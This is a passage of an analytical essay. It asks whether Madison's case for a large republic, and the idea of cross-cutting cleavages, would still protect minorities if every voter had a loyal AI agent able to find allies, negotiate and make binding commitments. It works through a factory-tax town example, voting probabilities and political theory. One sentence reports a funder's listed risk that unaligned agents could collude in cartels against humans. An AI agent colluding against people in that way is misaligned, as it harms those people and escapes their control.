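# Madison's control of factions and cross-cutting cleavages in a society of AI agents

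## Factions, cleavages and personal AI agents: the question and its terms

Madison's control of factions is an argument for why a large republic is safer than a small one from oppression by a majority. James Madison (1787) argued in *The Federalist 10*, a newspaper essay supporting the proposed United States Constitution, that a large population contains so many different interests that a majority will seldom share a motive to oppress, and will find it hard to act together if it does. Political scientists later added the related idea that where a society's divisions cut across one another, opponents on one question are often allies on the next, so no majority stays together for long. Madison's argument explicitly relies on the difficulty of organizing large numbers of people, and the later one may too. Personal AI agents, software systems that could look for allies, bargain and conclude agreements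 for the people they serve, might remove much of that difficulty. The question is how much of either safeguard would remain.

### A town, a factory and a tax

An invented town has 1,000 voters and one factory. Fifty voters own the factory, 350 work in it, and 600 have no tie to it. Someone proposes to shift $380,000 of the town's yearly taxes onto the owners. Each of the other 950 voters would pay $400 a year less, and each owner $7,600 more. The workers oppose the plan because they expect the factory to cut jobs. The remaining 600 would gain from it, and 501 votes are enough to pass it.

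Without agents, the plan would probably never reach a vote. The 600 do not know how many they are. Somebody would have to knock on doors, settle the details and keep the supporters united for months, while the owners, who are few and know each other, campaign against them. Few people would give up their evenings for $400 a year, especially since they would get the tax cut whether or not they helped.

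Suppose every voter now has an agent. Within an hour, the agents of the 600 have found one another, agreed on a text and exchanged promises to vote for it. The owners' agents are just as quick. They need to win over 100 of the 600, so they offer 100 residents of the nearby streets cheap heat from the factory's boilers, worth $500 a year to each, if the tax fails. This costs each owner $1,000 a year instead of $7,600. The 100 accept, because $500 is more than the $400 they would gain from the plan, which is now one vote short. But the 500 remaining supporters can win back one of the 100 by paying $200, or 40 cents each, and then the owners have to make another offer. Whether and when the bidding stops depends on which promises are kept.

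### Factions, coalitions and cleavages

Madison defined a faction as a number of citizens, either a majority or a minority, who are united by a shared passion or interest that goes against the rights of other citizens or the lasting interests of the community. The 600 are a faction if the tax wrongs the owners. If the tax only makes the owners pay for damage their factory does, the 600 are a majority but not a faction. Applying the definition therefore requires a judgement about rights, which counting votes cannot settle. Madison himself used taxes as an example. He thought that perhaps no other law gives the stronger party so great a temptation to be unjust, since every shilling it loads onto the smaller number is "a shilling saved to their own pockets".

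A coalition, by contrast, is any set of people who act together on one or more decisions, whatever their purpose.

A cleavage is a division that sorts a society into groups with differing political interests, such as class, religion or region. The town has one between people with a tie to the factory and people without. Suppose that it has another, between an upper town of 600 voters and a lower town of 400, which quarrel over where to build a school. The two divisions can combine in very different ways:

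| Group of voters | Cross-cutting | Reinforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Upper town, no tie to the factory | 360 | 600 |
| Lower town, no tie to the factory | 240 | 0 |
| Upper town, owners and workers | 240 | 0 |
| Lower town, owners and workers | 160 | 400 |

With cross-cutting cleavages, the 600 people who favour the tax split 360 to 240 over the school, and the 240 ally on that question with the owners and workers of the lower town. With reinforcing cleavages, the same 600 win both votes and the same 400 lose both. Most real societies lie between the two columns.

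### The scenario and the three powers

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person, its principal, in dealings with other people and their agents. Current agents typically combine a large language model with software tools that let it send messages, search or make payments. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce and interpret language.

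The scenario gives every adult one such agent. All the agents are equally capable, although the models now on sale are not. Each agent is loyal, meaning that it pursues its principal's interests as the principal would describe them on reflection and does not also serve its manufacturer. Loyalty does not include fairness to anyone else, so an agent whose principal wants the owners overtaxed will help to overtax them. An agent may join any number of coalitions at once, so a resident can belong to one group on taxes, another on the school and a third on noise. The rest of the political order stays as it is. People have one vote each, agents have none, and majorities decide within the limits of the constitution.

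Perfect coordination is the limiting case in which agents can find every possible deal, negotiate it without spending any time, effort or money, and bind their principals to it. A safeguard that still works in this case does not depend on the difficulty of organizing. Cases short of this limit need separate treatment, because a town whose agents have only some of these three abilities could be either safer or more dangerous than a town whose agents have all three.

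- **Finding allies.** The agent identifies people whose interests fit its principal's, including people the principal would never have met. Madison counted on the lack of this power when he wrote that a large majority would struggle "to discover their own strength".
- **Negotiating.** The agent settles what the allies will do together and what each of them gets for taking part.
- **Binding.** The agent commits its principal to an agreement that holds even when leaving would pay. In the strict sense, no party to a binding agreement can ever leave it.

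If the agents in the town could only find allies, the 600 would learn how many they are and then quarrel about the size of the tax. Negotiation lets them agree on a plan, but it lets the owners make a counter-offer just as easily. Binding pledges determine which agreement holds. If the 600 have already made pledges they cannot break, the owners' offer of cheap heat comes too late, but if 100 of them have bound themselves to the owners first, the tax fails. The secret ballot is an obstacle to either agreement because nobody can check how a resident voted.

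These powers are close to what Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, aims to develop. In February 2026 it published the second version of its programme thesis, *Scaling Trust*, by Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco. The thesis starts from the costs of finding the right people, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements, which economists call transaction costs and associate with Ronald Coase. It argues that AI is collapsing these costs, and it envisions agents as "faithful representatives" that can "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify on our behalf". Verifying can detect a broken promise without preventing it. The thesis therefore also describes credible commitments, in which cryptography or secure hardware would let an agent bind itself to a future course of action in a way that others can check. One example in the thesis, taken from a proposal by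 Seb Krier, is a delivery vehicle whose agent pays residents' agents for the pollution the vehicle brings into their street.

ARIA's programme focuses on coordination and leaves intelligence and alignment largely to the AI industry. By alignment it means keeping agents in step with their users' preferences, so agents' loyalty to their users is outside its focus. Its list of risks includes unequal access to agents, and collusion, in which unaligned agents or malicious actors form cartels against humans. In the town, Madison's danger would arise even with loyal agents and no malicious actors, because ordinary residents would take from their neighbours through agents that did exactly what those residents wanted.

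### Three outcomes

Cheap coordination could lead to three results that are easy to confuse, since each begins with a great many quick deals.

One is a series of shifting majorities. The tax coalition loses 100 members to the owners and wins one back, and next month the town divides along a different line over the school. Losers have a fair chance of winning later. Overlapping cleavages are supposed to produce this condition, but a single vote can still be ruinous, since the owners could lose their factory to a majority that dissolves the next day.

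A lasting dominant coalition is a group that keeps the same members for a long time and is large or strong enough to decide most questions. Suppose that 501 voters sign a pact to vote together on everything for ten years and to share what they gain. The tax on the owners is then only the first measure they pass, and the other 499 voters lose every time. The members need nothing in common except the pact, so this coalition could form even in a town with no deep cleavage.

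The remaining possibility is an agreement that includes everyone. Suppose smoke from the factory costs each of the 950 non-owners $300 a year in cleaning and doctors' bills, and a filter would cost $150,000 a year. If each non-owner pays the owners $200 a year to install and run it, each comes out $100 ahead, and the owners keep $40,000, or $800 apiece. But the 600 would still like their tax cut, so the owners are safe only if the agreement rules out the tax and binds the people who signed it.

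Unanimous consent also depends on what would happen without a deal. If the tax were otherwise certain to pass, the owners would do better to pay for the whole filter and give every other voter $150 a year. This would cost each owner $5,850, still less than $7,600, and each non-owner would get $450 in benefits instead of $400. All 1,000 people would sign this version too, but the owners would do so only under threat of the tax.

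### What agents can do in late 2026

The best evidence on finding and negotiating comes from small markets. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's Claude model interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents with $100 each then traded the employees' real belongings for a week on the office's messaging system, without a person approving any deals. In the run whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. They looked for matches and haggled in ordinary language, without a fixed protocol. One man ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In parallel runs, people whose agents ran on a weaker model did worse and did not seem to notice.

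The agents could not bind anyone in the sense defined above. The colleagues met and handed over the goods because their employer had arranged the exchange. Anthropic does not recommend deploying agents without human approval in this way, and says that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet.

A more controlled sequel tested how well an agent knows its principal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude about their reading for about five minutes. They also ranked ten books, and each agent's ranking matched its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the participants.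 This seriously limits the assumption of loyalty, since an agent that misreads its principal can join coalitions the principal would have refused. Knowing the person longer may well help, but political preferences are probably harder to elicit than taste in novels.

Other work is less encouraging about the bargaining itself. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents negotiating consumer purchases with one another varied widely in performance, overspent and made unreasonable transactions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents' supply-chain bargaining with the equilibrium that game theory predicts, to identify when an agent creates value, when it gives value to the other side, and when it destroys value by delaying or by accepting terms that leave its own principal worse off.

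Commercial products also keep people more closely involved than the scenario does. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a mode of the company's programming agent in which the user reviews, edits and approves a whole plan before the agent starts, and can still intervene while it works. The company introduced this mode partly because users tune out repeated requests for permission. That problem would be far worse in a town where agents might propose hundreds of coalitions a week.

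Binding is the least developed of the three powers. According to ARIA's description of its *Scaling Trust* programme, agents still cannot coordinate securely when the stakes are high, the parties do not trust one another and the environment is adversarial. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, the researcher Samuele Marro describes an exploratory project on negotiation and contract enforcement between such agents. The programme has nearly £50 million in funding, and the next cutoff for applications is 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. On the programme page, ARIA also announces an Arena, a physical site in the UK where agents will run organizations in a small economy, trade and operate machines.

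No society like the one in the scenario exists. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that present trends point towards a vast economy of AI agents closely connected to the human one, but this is a forecast. The evidence on how such agents would affect politics is therefore indirect. It comes from human electorates and legislatures, where organizing still takes considerable time and money, from mathematical results about voting and bargaining, and from experiments with agents in other settings. Some of those experiments have no human principals. *BazaarBench* (2026), for example, simulates a local second-hand market in which more than 80 agents act out personas and goals that the researchers wrote for them.

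Markets also differ from politics in that a sale needs the consent of both parties, which matters for Madison's problem. Either party can refuse a sale, but 501 voters can pass the factory tax and take money from 50 others who never agreed to it.

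## Madison's argument for a large republic, premise by premise

Madison wanted to protect people like the 50 factory owners while still leaving decisions to the majority. He gave no role in *The Federalist 10* to courts, a presidential veto or a bill of rights, and relied mainly on the size of the country. Madison's reasoning comes down to six premises:

1. Free people will always form factions, so a government can only control the effects.
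2. Where a faction is a minority, the majority can vote it down.
3. Where a faction is a majority, popular government gives it the power to oppress, and neither morality nor religion will reliably hold it back.
4. A larger republic contains more interests, which makes it less likely that a majority will share a motive to violate other people's rights.
5. If a majority does share such a motive, its members will find it harder in a larger republic to discover their strength and act together.
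6. People who know that their purpose is unjust distrust one another, and the distrust grows with the number whose agreement they need.

Madison concluded that majorities in a large republic will oppress others less often than majorities in a small one. According to Teaching American History's *Federalist 51*, a commentary on one of his later essays, these majorities will still sometimes be unjust, but less often.

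### Factions are permanent, and majorities judge their own cause

Madison considered two ways of removing the causes of faction and rejected both. A government could destroy liberty, without which factions cannot exist, but he compared this to abolishing air because it feeds fire. Or it could give all citizens the same opinions, passions and interests, which he thought impossible. People reason badly, and self-love biases their opinions. They also differ in their ability to acquire property, so they end up with different amounts and kinds of it and want different laws. Madison considered property the most common and durable source of factions, setting creditors against debtors and landowners against manufacturers, though he added that people with nothing serious to fight about will fight over trifles. Loyal AI agents would not change this, since they would pursue their principals' conflicting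 interests.

Madison spent only two sentences on minority factions. He argued that they can obstruct the government and disturb the country, but that the majority will defeat them in a regular vote. The political scientist Weiner (2017), in *After Federalist No. 10*, points out that this assumes a government that does not hand out small economic favours. A subsidy of $30 million spread over 100 million taxpayers costs each of them 30 cents, and nobody organizes a campaign to save 30 cents, as the economist Mancur Olson's work on groups would predict. If every taxpayer had an agent that could object without effort or expense, even a 30-cent loss would be worth objecting to. Agents might therefore make Madison's premise about minority factions truer than it is now.

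Madison worried more about majority factions. Courts do not let a man judge his own case, because his interest would bias him, but Madison observed that legislators do this all the time. When a legislature considers a law on private debts, creditors and debtors are both parties and judges, and the more numerous side will probably win. He did not rely on wise statesmen to balance these interests, since they "will not always be at the helm". He did not rely on conscience either, because it often fails to restrain individuals and grows weaker as more of them act together. He saw two remaining remedies: either something must keep a majority from having the same unjust motive at the same time, or its numbers and location must keep it from acting on that motive.

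A small direct democracy has neither safeguard. Its citizens govern in person, so a majority will nearly always share some passion or interest, and meeting in an assembly lets them communicate and agree on what to do.

### More interests, fewer shared motives

Madison gave no figures, but a simple model shows how a variety of interests could protect people. Suppose that a republic consists of *m* equal-sized interests, and that the members of each vote alike. Each interest favours a proposed oppressive measure with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and the measure passes if more than half favour it.

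With three interests, the measure passes if exactly two favour it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, or if all three do, which has a probability of 0.3³ = 0.027. Together that makes 21.6%. For any odd number *m* of interests and any probability *p*, the chance of a majority is

P = Σ C(m, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(m − k), summed over every k greater than m/2,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways of choosing k interests out of m. The table gives the result for republics of three sizes and several assumptions about the interests.

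| Chance that an interest favours the measure | 3 interests | 9 interests | 21 interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, independently | 21.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| 0.5, independently | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.7, independently | 78.4% | 90.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.3 on average, with shared passions | 24.0% | 19.6% | 19.5% |

If each interest has a 0.3 chance of being in favour, the danger of a majority in favour falls from about one in five to about one in forty as the republic grows from three interests to 21. Two of three interests can easily be in favour by chance, but among 21 the share in favour usually stays near 30%, so a majority of eleven is rare.

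When the probability that each interest favours the measure is above 0.5, the same averaging works against the victims. If that probability is 0.7, enlarging the republic from three interests to 21 raises the chance of oppression from 78.4% to 97.4%. A larger republic therefore protects people only from measures that most interests would reject on their own. Madison's example of religion fits this condition. He wrote that a sect might become a political faction in one part of the country, but the variety of sects elsewhere would keep it from controlling the national government. That variety offers protection because no sect wants another to rule. It would do little to protect unbelievers if nearly every sect wanted to punish unbelief.

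In the last row of the table, interests no longer decide independently. In one year out of five, a passion sweeps the country and raises each interest's probability of favouring the measure to 0.7. In the other four years the probability is 0.2, so the average is still 0.3. Going from three interests to nine now helps a little, and going from nine to 21 hardly helps, because in a passionate year the measure nearly always passes, however many interests there are.

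Madison expected such waves to stop at state borders. He thought a "rage for paper money" or for the abolition of debts was less likely to take hold of the whole Union than of one state. Weiner traces this confidence to two further assumptions, that passions are short-lived and that news travels slowly enough for them to fade before they spread. If so, slow communication both makes a majority hard to organize and helps keep interests independent of one another. Personal agents might spread a panic faster or talk their principals out of it, and we can't tell which from Madison's argument.

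The model also leaves out differences in the size of interest groups. If debtors make up 60% of the voters, they are a majority no matter how many other groups there are. The model also assigns each person to a single group, although most people belong to several that overlap.

### Finding allies, making terms and keeping them

Even when a majority shares an unjust motive, its members must organize before they can act on it. Debtors who all want relief, for example, have to learn how many they are, agree on which debts the law will cancel and by how much, and stay together until the vote while creditors try to tempt some of them away. Finding one another removes the first obstacle, negotiating removes the second, and binding commitments remove the third.

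The distrust that Madison described seems to combine a fear of exposure with a fear that allies will take what they want and then leave. If each person who hears of a shameful plan has a 99% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that everyone does so is about 90% among ten people, 37% among 100, and 0.2% among 600. Binding promises would remove the fear of desertion. The fear of exposure is harder to remove, but agents could reduce it by keeping each principal's consent confidential until enough others had consented for the plan to succeed, so that nobody would have to admit to supporting a plan that failed.

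Even among humans, it is unclear how much shame restrained majorities. Carey (1995), in *Madison's Theory of the Republic*, doubts that shame would restrain factions as ruthless as those Madison describes, and puts more weight on the suspicion that diverse interests feel towards one another. People who overtax a minority may also sincerely believe that the minority deserves it, in which case they would have no guilty motive to hide and could recruit openly.

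Perfect coordination therefore removes Madison's last two premises almost completely. A majority with a shared motive could learn its own size, draft its law and stay united. The remaining premise is that a variety of interests makes a shared motive rare.

But this protection weakens too, because Madison's large republic depended on people being able to explore only a few of the coalitions open to them. Agents that can find every possible deal would test many measures. The 2.6% in the table is the chance that one given measure gets a majority among 21 interests. If the agents try 100 measures, each with an independent 2.6% chance, the probability that at least one gets a majority is 1 − 0.974^100, or about 93%.

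Negotiation also lets people give others a motive they didn't have before. Suppose supporters of the measure can win over five more interests by promising them a share of the proceeds. They then need only six of the 21 at the start, and the chance of that is about 64%. The victims' agents would make counter-offers, as the factory owners' agents did in the town, so 64% is not an estimate of how often such measures would pass. But the example shows that the fourth premise covers only the motives people already have, and not those that others can create by offering a share of the proceeds.

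### How large is too large?

Five weeks before Madison's essay appeared, an opponent of the Constitution writing as Brutus argued in *Brutus, no. 1* that a free republic could not survive over a territory as large as the United States. He wrote that the people of a republic need similar manners, sentiments and interests, or their representatives will quarrel endlessly and the government will hardly be able to act. He also argued that a legislature large enough to know the minds of millions would be too large to do business.

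His most serious objection is that the distance Madison relied on to keep citizens from ganging up on their neighbours would also keep them from removing bad rulers. People in Georgia and New Hampshire would not know one another's minds, so they could not act together to replace their representatives. The officers of such a government would soon escape popular control and use their power to enrich and advance themselves.

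Madison largely accepted this. Weiner quotes a letter to Thomas Jefferson, written about a month before the essay came out, in which Madison says his theory "can only hold within a sphere of a mean extent". People in too small a republic can combine too easily to oppress the weaker party, while people in too large a one may find it too hard to form a "defensive concert" against those who run the government. His best answer to Brutus is therefore that a republic should be of middling size, and that the United States was not yet too large. He disagreed with Brutus's complaint about clashing interests, since he counted on the clash. He would leave local matters to the state legislatures and give only the large common ones to the Union.

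In December 1791 Madison explained what could change how large a republic should be. His short National Gazette essay on how opinion limits governments, *Public Opinion*, conceded that in a larger country the public's real opinion is harder to ascertain and easier to counterfeit. Each citizen also feels less significant, which may be bad for liberty. But good roads, domestic commerce, a free press, newspapers and representatives who travel back and forth make it easier for people to exchange views. Madison considered this "equivalent to a contraction of territorial limits", and favourable to liberty where those limits "may be too extensive". By 1834, Weiner reports, he was optimistic about enlarging the Union, because steamboats and railways had made communication across it quicker than it had once been between remote parts of Virginia.

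Easier communication helps citizens if their country is too large for them to defend themselves against their government. If the country is already small enough for that, Madison's reasoning implies that easier communication also helps a majority combine against other citizens. Weiner believes that faster communication is no longer useful in the United States, because messages now travel faster than passions can cool. This claim is plausible but far from established, because his evidence consists of illustrations such as political slogans and the response to a president's tweets.

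Agents would shrink the territory, in Madison's sense, almost to nothing. This would make it easier for people to act together, but the number of interests would stay about the same, since agents, like railways, would not turn farmers into manufacturers. A country of agents would combine the easy communication of a town meeting with the varied interests of a continent, a case Madison did not discuss in either essay. It would answer Brutus's complaint about Georgia and New Hampshire, because voters in both states could agree on new candidates within an hour, though they could agree just as quickly on whom to overtax.

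### Do the obstacles stop just majorities too?

Carey asks why a republic's large size should stop only factious majorities, when the same obstacles hinder virtuous ones. The town's 950 non-owners, for example, all suffer from the factory's smoke. If they are scattered and do not know how many they are, they will find it hard to get a filter installed, even though their demand is reasonable.

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956; expanded edition 2013), the political scientist Robert Dahl points to a related weakness. Madison's theory aims at a republic without tyranny, which Dahl defines as the severe deprivation of a natural right. But Dahl finds that Madison and his contemporaries never clearly specified the natural rights and agreed on them only in the abstract. Without an agreed list, people cannot easily tell which majorities should fail. An obstacle that makes large groups hard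 to organize then looks like an obstacle to all majorities, and it favours whoever gains from the status quo.

Dahl also says that no political group has ever admitted to being hostile to the community's interests. Weiner replies that a faction, like a criminal, can be guilty without confessing. This is fair, but it shows only that unjust majorities exist, not that a large territory hinders them more than it hinders just majorities.

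Three better replies exist, and agents would weaken each of them.

One of Madison's premises is that only people who know their purpose is unjust have to fear exposure. A just majority can therefore advertise for members in the newspapers, while an unjust one has to recruit in secret. This means a republic's size hinders unjust majorities somewhat more than just ones, although much less so if unjust majorities usually believe their purpose is just. Agents that keep confidences would let unjust majorities organize almost as easily as just ones.

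Carey answers that a large republic produces what he calls an independent force. On most questions only a few interests have much at stake, so the legislators with nothing to gain either way can judge the dispute like a jury. These are different legislators each time. Having no stake, they are likely to apply the community's accepted norms, which favour harmless proposals over predatory ones. This is the most convincing account of why size should hinder unjust majorities more than just ones, but it depends heavily on people staying out of most disputes. Carey fears that an active government draws every interest into the struggle for benefits, until hardly anyone can remain neutral. He blames the growth of government since the New Deal and the egalitarian ideas behind it. That diagnosis is controversial, but the mechanism does not depend on his politics. In the calculation above, the five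 interests that accepted a share of the proceeds had no quarrel with the victims, and they could have judged the proposal impartially if its supporters had not offered them that share.

The remaining reply, which concerns time, draws on Weiner (2013). *James Madison and the Legitimacy of Majority Factions* argues that Madison only wanted to make factious majorities harder to form, and never denied that a persistent majority was entitled to rule. Madison defended the legitimacy of the Missouri Compromise of 1820, although he believed a faction was behind it. On this reading, a just majority may have to wait but can win in the end, and a majority that rests on passion will probably have dissolved before then. Perfect coordination shortens the wait to minutes. Voters could still require a delay by law, for example by making the legislature pass every bill twice, a year apart. That delay would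 not depend on slow communication, but agents that can bind their principals for a year could outlast it.

Dahl later attacked the claim about size more directly, concluding in *James Madison* (2005) that later experience contradicts the conjecture that a larger republic is less exposed to faction. He also describes how experience of the new government changed Madison's mind. Madison came to regard a minority as the greatest threat and concluded that the majority had to organize its own political party to protect its rights. The difficulty of organizing is a defect for that purpose, and AI agents that removed the difficulty would be doing what the older Madison wanted.

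### Representatives and divided government

Madison also expected a republic to benefit from elected representatives, who might "refine and enlarge the public views". He admitted that factious men might instead win votes by intrigue and then betray the voters. He thought a large republic had two advantages. It would offer more suitable candidates for each seat, and candidates would find it harder to win over many thousands of voters by bribery or trickery. Carey accepts that voters would have a wider choice but finds no convincing reason why they would use it well.

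Representatives are few and meet in one place, so they have always been able to find allies and make deals with one another. Agents would therefore change dealmaking less inside a legislature than outside it. Their larger effect would be to increase the pressure on representatives. Weiner notes that the public already expects politicians to respond at once. If every constituent had an agent that checked each vote and organized support for a challenger after every disappointment, representatives would have little freedom left to refine the public's views.

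Madison's second safeguard is the division of power. In *The Federalist No. 51* (February 1788), he described a "double security" for the people's rights. The Constitution divides power between the states and the national government, and each divides its share among separate departments. The governments control each other, and each controls itself. Madison offered this mainly as protection against rulers. He saw only two ways to guard against an unjust majority. A country could create an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary king, but that authority might side with the majority or turn against everyone. Or the country could contain so many kinds of citizens that an unjust majority would be very improbable. This second method repeats the argument of the earlier essay.

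Divided government can still slow a majority down, even when people are easy to organize. Agents may unite 501 of the town's 1,000 voters in an hour, but if the tax also needs the consent of a state government elected by other voters, the majority has to win there too. Written limits on what a majority may do work in a similar way, though Madison expected less of them. As Carey recounts, he admitted that "paper barriers" against the power of the community might seem too weak to deserve attention. He supported a bill of rights partly because it could turn public opinion against abuses.

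All of these arrangements delay a majority, because it has to win several elections for different bodies in different years. A coalition that breaks up after its first victory will rarely win them all, but one that keeps its members for ten years can wait for each election in turn.

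## Cross-cutting cleavages: why overlapping divisions might prevent a lasting majority

Whether a coalition keeps its members depends partly on what else divides them. Madison's argument relied on the number of interests in a country, while the later argument about cross-cutting cleavages concerns how those interests overlap in the same people. A country can have many interests that hardly overlap.

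In a hypothetical country, the coast and the interior each have four trades and four churches of their own. None of these sixteen groups is close to a majority, but everyone on the coast wants free trade, secular schools and money for harbours, while everyone in the interior wants tariffs, church schools and money for roads. If 55% of the voters live on the coast, they win every time. Another country might have only two classes and two churches but no lasting majority, because each church contains both classes, and questions of class and religion divide people differently.

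Cross-cutting divisions make it much less likely that the same voters keep losing. Suppose a 60% majority decides each question. If a voter's side on one question is unrelated to their side on the next, 16% of voters lose two questions in a row, about 1% lose five, and about one in 10,000 loses ten. If the same 60% form the majority every time, the other 40% lose all ten.

### From Simmel to Dahl

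The German sociologist Georg Simmel described the pattern in *Soziologie* (1908), although he was more interested in individuals than in majority rule. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, Nicholas Spykman's English adaptation, describes some social circles as concentric, such as a nation, a class within it and a subdivision of that class. A person who belongs to all three shares that position with many others. Someone who also joins clubs and scientific societies unconnected with his business belongs to several intersecting circles, and few others belong to the same combination. Simmel thought that such a position could bring conflict with other people and within oneself, but still strengthened individuality. He also noticed that people oppose those they cooperate with. Merchants, for example, combine to influence commercial legislation and keep prices up while competing with one another.

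The American sociologist Edward Alsworth Ross argued in *The Principles of Sociology* (1920) that a society with a dozen oppositions running in every direction is in less danger of falling apart than one split along a single line.

The political scientist David Truman applied the idea to interest groups in *The Governmental Process* (1951). He pointed out that members of one organization also belong to others, which he called overlapping membership. Leaders who press a demand too hard may therefore divide their own followers.

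Coser (1956), in *The Functions of Social Conflict*, suggested that the more conflicts a society has, the less intense they are. People who take part in many disputes commit only partly to each, and their energies go in too many directions to build up behind a single split. He expected this only if the disputes don't challenge the society's basic values and people are free to pursue them openly. A close-knit group that suppresses disagreement accumulates grievances, which all come out at once when a fight starts. A group in a struggle with outsiders also demands its members' full commitment and tolerates little dissent.

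Seymour Martin Lipset linked overlapping memberships to the survival of democracy. In a 1960 passage quoted in *Crosscutting Cleavages and Political Conflict* (Gordon, Landa and Le Bihan, 2015), he says that people are less tolerant of other opinions when all their groups push them towards the same political choice. Where many people feel pulled in different directions, he argued, they have an interest in keeping political conflict mild.

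Dahl was more concerned with who gets to govern. In a 1971 book, he argued that conflict is more likely to stay moderate if no ethnic, religious or regional subculture is "indefinitely" shut out of government. Gordon and colleagues therefore distinguish a sociological mechanism, in which overlapping ties make people more sympathetic to their opponents, from a political one, in which overlap lets groups share power or take turns holding it. The political mechanism could work even among people who feel no sympathy for one another, so it is the more promising of the two in a society where agents do the bargaining.

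### Two societies with the same majorities

Two imaginary societies are voting on a higher property tax and a ban on Sunday trading. In both, 60% of voters want the tax and 60% want the ban. The societies differ only in how much these two majorities overlap. The percentages follow an example in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983) by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, and his *Erratum* (1984) corrected the example's labels.

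| Opinion on the tax and the ban | Votes won | Reinforcing society | Cross-cutting society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | Both | 55% | 35% |
| Yes to the tax, no to the ban | The tax only | 5% | 25% |
| No to the tax, yes to the ban | The ban only | 5% | 25% |
| No to both | Neither | 35% | 15% |

If people vote on each measure separately and sincerely, both measures pass in both societies. In the reinforcing society, 55% of voters win both votes, 10% win one and 35% win neither. In the cross-cutting society, 35% win both, 50% win one and 15% win neither.

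Overlap spreads the same number of victories over more people. In both societies, 60% of voters win each vote, so the average voter wins 1.2 votes out of two.

*Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller 1992) defines permanent winners as people who are on the winning side of every choice, and permanent losers as people who are always on the losing side. A permanent majority is a majority made up entirely of permanent winners. On these two votes, the 55% who say yes to both form a permanent majority. The cross-cutting society also has permanent winners, but they are only 35% of the voters and cannot pass anything alone. They need votes from opponents of the ban to pass the tax, and from opponents of the tax to pass the ban.

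If opinions on the tax and the ban were unrelated, the four groups in the table would make up 36%, 24%, 24% and 16% of the voters, which is within one point of the cross-cutting society. Miller's formula also allows a more extreme case, with 20% saying yes to both, 40% in each of the mixed groups, and nobody saying no to both. Everyone would then win at least one vote. But 20% would still win both, because Miller proves that with two such issues, people who hold both majority opinions always outnumber those who hold neither. In this example the gap is 20 points however the opinions overlap. With three issues, it is possible that nobody wins every vote. If a different third of the population loses each vote, every measure passes with two-thirds in favour and everybody loses once.

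A society can also avoid permanent losers without overlapping divisions if it has only one major dispute and people's positions on it differ by degree. Suppose the dispute is over how much to spend on schools. Miller shows that somebody can lose every choice between two budgets only if a majority wants one of the two extremes. Otherwise, even the people who want the largest budget will sometimes win, for example when the choice is between a small budget and a tiny one. Miller gives such minor wins little weight because he expects the final choice to be the one the middle voter wants.

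### Four ways in which overlap could restrain a majority

Overlap could make majorities milder because it leaves many people with divided loyalties. In the cross-cutting society, half of the voters hold one majority opinion and one minority opinion, compared with a tenth in the reinforcing society. A voter can want a tax and dislike a ban without feeling any conflict until she has to choose between two parties that she agrees with on only one measure each, or until her friends are on one side and her colleagues on the other. This mechanism depends entirely on human psychology, and an agent that dealt with each measure separately might spare its principal the conflict.

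Overlap also divides groups internally, which gives their leaders a reason to moderate. Suppose the leaders of the campaign for the tax also back the ban and lose every supporter who dislikes it. They keep 55% of the voters in the reinforcing society, but only 35% in the cross-cutting society, where they lose their majority. Even if they cared only about votes, leaders in the cross-cutting society would do better to stay quiet about Sunday trading or propose something milder than a ban.

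But this mechanism does depend on groups that deal with several questions at once, as parties do. People join such groups partly because belonging to a separate one for every question would be exhausting. An agent could put its principal in one coalition for the tax and another against the Sunday trading ban. The tax coalition would then need no position on Sunday trading, and its leaders would not have to worry about members who disagree about it. Easier organization therefore weakens the mechanism even if everyone's interests stay the same.

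A third source of restraint is that people who lose one vote may win another. In both societies, 40% of the voters lose on the tax. One in eight of these losers wins on the ban in the reinforcing society, compared with five in eight in the cross-cutting society. The pattern of interests and the rules for counting votes determine who wins and loses, so the results would be the same if everybody hated everybody else, or if agents cast all the votes as their principals wished. Vote trading could change the results, however. Miller argued in 1983 that the patterns pluralists considered stabilizing are essentially the ones in which majority rule is unstable according to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

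Whether winning on the ban reconciles people to losing on the tax depends on psychology, or at least on how much each measure matters to them. Peace is weak evidence that they are reconciled. Gordon and colleagues note that permanent losers may put up with their position simply because they would lose too much by rebelling.

Finally, people who oppose each other on one issue may soon need each other's votes on another, so they have a reason not to ruin each other now. If two randomly chosen voters disagree about the tax, the chance that they agree about the ban is 52% in the cross-cutting society and 19% in the reinforcing one. (Political scientists have based measures of overlap on similar counts of pairs.) This restraint requires foresight, though not affection, and agents might have more foresight than their principals. It also requires that future votes still be undecided. If agents could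 make binding agreements today about next year's votes, a majority would have less reason to treat people well in case it needed their help later.

Overlapping divisions may have protected a vulnerable interest in British politics between 1688 and 1742. Gordon and colleagues summarize the political scientist David Stasavage's account, in which landowners and financiers quarrelled over taxes and finance. Most of the government's creditors were financiers, and a land tax serviced the debt. A simple contest between landowners and financiers might have endangered that tax. But landowners disagreed about religious toleration, and those who favoured it were closer to the creditors on that issue. The Whigs held together a coalition of landed and moneyed interests by compromising on religion, the royal succession and the land tax. According to Stasavage, this helped Britain make a credible promise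 to repay its debts, and so borrow cheaply for its wars. The creditors were rather like the factory owners in the town, except that they had something other than money to bargain with.

### When one division outweighs the rest

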